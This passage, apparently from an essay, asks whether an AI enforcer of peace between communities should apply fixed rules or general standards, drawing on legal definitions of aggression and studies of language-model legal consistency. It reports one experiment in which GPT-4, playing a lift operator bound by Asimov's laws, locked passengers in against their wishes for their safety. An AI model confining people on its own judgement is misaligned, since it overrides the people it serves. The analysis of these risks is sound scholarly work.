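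Private directives would prevent many honest mistakes, but they would be less predictable than a published list. A community that gets its orders only on the day it must act cannot plan for next year, and its neighbours cannot rely on orders they have not seen. Estonia could read in the London Conventions what the Soviet Union had promised not to do, whereas with private directives it would have had to trust that the Soviet Union had received the right ones.

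A hostile government can evade a general standard as well as a closed list, because it can misrepresent its circumstances. For example, if every government must take "reasonable" steps to stop raiders from leaving its territory, one that finds the raiders useful can exaggerate the cost of better policing.

Most importantly, the cost comparison leaves out the power of whoever interprets the law. In Casey and Niblett's account, lawmakers still have to choose the law's goal. An enforcer told to minimize deaths might order the victim of a small invasion to surrender, while one told to prevent any border from being moved by force might fight a long war over an empty island. If its makers leave the goal vague, the machine chooses between these policies itself. Coan and Surden (2025) list general wording and difficulty of amendment among the features that make constitutional interpretation distinctive.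 An enforcer's mandate would probably share these features, and communities that could not easily amend it would have to live with the machine's interpretation.

*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example of what a broad mandate can permit. In it, OpenAI's GPT-4 played a lift operator bound by Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to let a human come to harm. After passengers mentioned a lockdown against a deadly virus, a couple asked to go to the lobby. GPT-4 shut the doors and kept them inside for their own safety. It later released them, reasoning that holding them longer might do more harm than good. An AI peacekeeper told to prevent all harm between communities could justify confining a whole population in the same way.

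### Six acts under three definitions

The three main legal definitions mix rules and standards in different proportions. The London Conventions of 1933, which list forbidden acts, come closest to a pure rule. The 1974 Definition combines a list with the Security Council's discretion, and Article 8 bis of the Rome Statute combines the same list with the "manifest" threshold.

In each hypothetical case below, state B acts against state A, which has not used force. No court has applied all three definitions to such a set of cases, so the entries are inferences from the definitions' wording and from past rulings and debates.

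| What B does | 1933 list | 1974 Definition | Article 8 bis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sends forty soldiers across the border for one night, killing three guards | Caught | Left to judgement, because the raid may be too slight | Left to judgement, but probably not manifest |
| Gives weapons, but no other help, to rebels who live and fight in A | Not caught | Not caught by the list, though the Council could add it | Not caught, on the usual reading of the same list |
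| Broadcasts calls for A's soldiers to mutiny | Not caught | Not caught | Not caught |
| Forbids its companies to trade with A | Not caught | Not caught | Not caught |
| Lands commandos in A without consent to free B's citizens from hijackers | Caught, whatever the reason | Left to judgement | Left to judgement, but a conviction is very unlikely |
| Invades A and occupies a province | Caught | Caught, unless the Council excuses it | Almost certainly caught, if B has no arguable legal defence |

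Replacing a rule with a standard changes the result mainly for the two raids. Under the 1933 list, B is an aggressor whether its soldiers came to kill border guards or to free hostages. A standard lets the enforcer treat the two raids differently, but it also gives every raider a reason to claim it came to rescue someone.

The choice between a rule and a standard matters much less for incitement and embargoes, which fall outside all three definitions because the drafters limited the definitions to armed force. A community that fears propaganda would need a wider definition, whether it was written as a rule or a standard.

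The drafters also gave judges and diplomats different kinds of discretion. Judges can use the word "manifest" only to exclude acts from the criminal law, whereas the Security Council can also add acts to the 1974 list. The power to add is more dangerous in an enforcer with an army, because the enforcer could go to war over something that nobody had forbidden. The power to excuse acts is safer overall, though not for the victim of an excused attack.

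### What speed and impartiality could fix

Nobody has built such an enforcer, so we can only infer its advantages over the Security Council and the courts from the failures of those institutions. An impartial enforcer could close several gaps they have left.

The veto is the clearest example of a problem that would be smaller for an AI enforcer. An enforcer with no allies could have judged the American and Israeli strikes on Iran in 2026 by the same test as Iran's attacks on its neighbours. Jurisdiction would also be a smaller problem, since an enforcer with authority over every community would not need the attacker's consent.

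An AI enforcer could also establish facts faster than the ICJ, which did not rule on the Gulf attacks of 1987 until 2003. Cameras and radar along every border might have shown within minutes who shelled Mainila in 1939.

These improvements depend on the enforcer staying impartial. A company or government that could retrain it or switch it off would have something close to a veto. Communities could also feed it false evidence, and a machine that reacts within minutes leaves little time to discover the forgery.

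Better evidence would help less with disputes about what the law should be. In 1971 an enforcer could have counted the Bengalis whom the Pakistani army was killing, but it could not have determined from the count whether India was entitled to invade to stop the killing. It could have asked everyone in Goa how they wished to be governed, but somebody would first have had to decide that the people of Goa, rather than all Indians or all Portuguese citizens, should settle the question. Even if an enforcer calculated exactly how much money an embargo costs the target, governments would still disagree about whether refusing to trade is coercion.

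Claims of an imminent attack fall somewhere between the cases that suit fixed rules and those that suit general standards. An enforcer with good intelligence on an opponent might discover an order to launch an attack, but until the opponent gives that order, the enforcer can only judge how much risk a community should have to bear.

An AI could answer such questions, but the communities live apart because they answer them differently. Many would therefore see the AI's answer as one more opinion, backed by an army.

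### Gaps that states left on purpose

A stronger objection to relying on an enforcer's skill at interpretation is that states often wanted the ambiguity. In 1974 they could agree on the phrase "other relevant circumstances" only because each side had its own view of whether the phrase covered a state's purposes. He and colleagues note that vague drafting can help build consensus on a law in the same way, because each side can read its preferred meaning into the text. An enforcer that picked one meaning would be imposing a definition that one side had refused to accept.

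AI can sometimes work out what the parties to an unclear text would have agreed. Arbel and Hoffman (2026), in *Generative Gap Filling*, hid a negotiated term in real contracts and asked people and language models to predict it from the rest of the document and a situation in which the term would matter. Lay people were right about half the time, which is twice the rate expected by chance, experienced lawyers 59 percent of the time, and language models 88 percent. The models' accuracy fell to about 60 percent when the parties had chosen something unusual.

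But the parties to each of those contracts had agreed on the hidden term, so there was an answer to recover. Arbel and Hoffman limit their conclusion to cases in which the parties did not deliberately disagree. The 1974 record shows that governments disagreed about purposes and self-determination. An AI that supplied a term on those points would be making new law, because there is no agreed term to recover.

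The objection does not apply to every gap. The delegates of 1974 could hardly have left out cyberattacks on power stations on purpose, so reading "any weapons" to include them does not override a compromise. Other omissions are unambiguous. The negotiators chose to leave mere support for armed bands off the list, and an enforcer should respect that choice.

Because enforcement was weak, the states that drafted the 1974 Definition also risked little by accepting vague wording. Britain and the United States could veto any Security Council action based on a reading they disliked, and smaller states knew that the Council might do nothing at all. The drafters did not have to plan for an enforcer that would act on every breach. If they had, they would probably have fought much harder over each word, though this is a guess. That is a good reason not to give the Definition to an AI enforcer unchanged.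 Communities could still negotiate a new text that names the questions they have left open and forbids the enforcer to use force over them.

### How consistently do language models interpret legal texts?

Researchers have tested language models on contracts, court cases and rules for chatbots, so applying their results to a war is an inference. But an enforcer that gave two communities different answers to the same question would fail at the simplest part of its job.

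Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, summarised 500 American appeals on which the judges had split. They asked three models from 2024 which side should win each case, repeating the question twenty times in identical words with randomness set as low as possible. Claude 3.5 gave inconsistent answers on 10.6 percent of the questions, GPT-4o on 43 percent and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4 percent. A legal expert who reviewed pairs of contradictory answers found no unsound analysis in them. The answers differed in how much weight they gave each argument, for instance on whether a restriction was more extensive than necessary. Deciding whether force is "proportionate" requires the same kind of weighing.

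The wording of a question can also change a model's verdict. In *Prompting from the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) gave fifteen models 138 insurance disputes, such as whether a satnav counts as a car "accessory". They phrased each question in nine ways, for example by asking whether the customer was covered or was not covered. Only 9 of the 2,070 combinations of model and dispute produced the same verdict under all nine phrasings. At best, GPT-4's answers could be used to predict the majority view of ordinary people in 83 percent of the disputes, compared with 61 percent for always guessing "covered".

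Some of those phrasings would confuse people too, and most of the models were small or had little training beyond predicting text. Newer systems do better. Purushothama and colleagues cite a follow-up in which GPT-5, when allowed to reason first, gave fairly steady answers across phrasings, though they still did not match human judgements well. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) found that leading models scored 97 to 99 percent on the American law school admission test whatever instructions they received. But disputes over aggression often lack the agreed answers that this test has.

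Agreement between models is also weak evidence that they are right. In the study of appeals, pairs of models chose the same winner 70 to 79 percent of the time, but each agreed with the court only 46 to 54 percent of the time. Similar training or a slant in the summaries might explain this. Either way, a panel of AI judges could agree more often than their accuracy justifies.

A study by He and colleagues came closest to testing a mandate for an enforcer. They adapted 56 rules from the constitution that the AI company Anthropic wrote for its model Claude, and asked five other models whether chatbot conversations complied with them. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the rest in more than half of the conversations. For the rule that a response must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", there was disagreement in more than 85 percent of them.

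Telling the models how to interpret the rules, for example narrowly or broadly, helped, and so did redrafting the rules. To measure disagreement, the researchers had one model judge each rule under twelve methods of interpretation. A score of zero means that all twelve gave the same verdict. A duty to "minimize overall threats to humanity" scored 0.413. Changing it to a duty to "prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm to humanity" lowered the score to 0.033.

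Redrafting can also change what a rule requires. A duty to "discourage and oppose" torture became a duty not to "promote or condone" it, and a chatbot can meet the new duty by saying nothing. The five models tended to read rules broadly unless told otherwise. If an enforcer read "aggression" as broadly, it would intervene more often than the drafters expected.

Consistency can also weaken judgement. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that 31 American federal judges had already decided. Precedent strongly affected its decisions, but sympathy for the defendant did not. In an April 2026 lecture, reported in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Posner described another experiment, in which human judges and an AI decided which jurisdiction's law applied to a dispute. The human judges varied and sometimes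 made mistakes, while the AI applied the law consistently and without error. Posner doubted that this made it a better judge. However, being unmoved by sympathy is mostly an advantage in enforcing a border rule, since every government tries to look like the victim.

Following the right steps does not guarantee sound judgement either. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), a small study of free speech cases at the European Court of Human Rights, GPT-5.4 usually went through the court's four-step test even without being told to. But its accuracy in predicting results reflected that one outcome was more common, not that it had really applied the test.

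If the rules were amended, an AI enforcer might also apply the new version to earlier acts, and punish a community for a raid or an embargo that was lawful when it happened. In *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (2026), nine model set-ups scored above 70 percent on cases governed by the new version of a statute and below 25 percent on cases governed by the old one. The newer GPT-5.6 Sol scored 41 percent on the old-law cases with little reasoning effort and 33 percent with the most.

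### An enforcer that obeys the law

Other researchers ask how to make AI systems obey the law themselves. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) describes a proposal by O'Keefe and colleagues that AI agents should refuse illegal actions even when these would serve the people they work for. The proposal draws on the law of agency, under which an employee cannot excuse a crime by citing the boss's orders. Maas and Olasunkanmi applied a similar idea to treaties in 2025. Before acting, their agent would consider whether the action breaks a chosen treaty, and refuse if it does. *Mind The Gap* (2026) objects that a language model predicts words from statistical patterns rather than weighing legal risk as a judge does. This objection is weaker if the predictions are reliable, which the studies of consistency try to measure.

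An enforcer has a harder task than an obedient agent. An obedient agent that is unsure whether an action is legal can usually decline without doing much damage, but people die if an enforcer declines to act while one community is shelling another.

An AI enforcer would still need laws of its own. Only states can commit aggression, so an AI that wrongly bombed a city would not be an aggressor unless it was acting for a state. Criminal law is no better suited because it depends on what a person knew or intended, and *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) notes that such concepts cannot be straightforwardly applied to AI systems. It adds that conduct that is harmless when humans do it may be harmful at a machine's speed and scale. For example, a patrol that watches one bridge is harmless, but a system that watches every border and reads every government's messages has a power that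 the drafters of these texts did not consider.

### Rules for force, standards for lesser measures

None of these researchers proposes a mandate for an AI peacekeeper, but their results and the history of the definitions suggest that whether the enforcer should follow fixed rules or general standards depends on what it would do with its finding.

A short, published rule suits the decision to use force. If one community's army occupies or bombards another's territory, the enforcer drives it back, regardless of who had the better cause. Communities can see for themselves whether the enforcer followed such a rule, and the models' trouble with weighing arguments matters less. A standard suits measures that the enforcer can reverse, such as fines and compensation. After the night raid or the landing of the commandos, the enforcer could investigate, publish its reasons and hear an appeal. It could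 also apply several reasonable methods of interpretation to each case, as He and colleagues did, and refrain from force whenever they led to different verdicts. Incitement and embargoes would stay outside its mandate until the communities agreed on what to forbid.

This arrangement gives up much justice for predictability. In East Pakistan in December 1971, an enforcer following it would have driven out the Indian army and left the Bengalis with a government that was killing them. The communities could add a rule against mass killing, which leaves evidence that an enforcer could verify. The enforcer would then police what happens inside communities as well as between them, and the communities would have to agree to that too. Nozick and Alexander rely on people's freedom to leave a bad community, but millions fled East Pakistan and this did not protect those who stayed.
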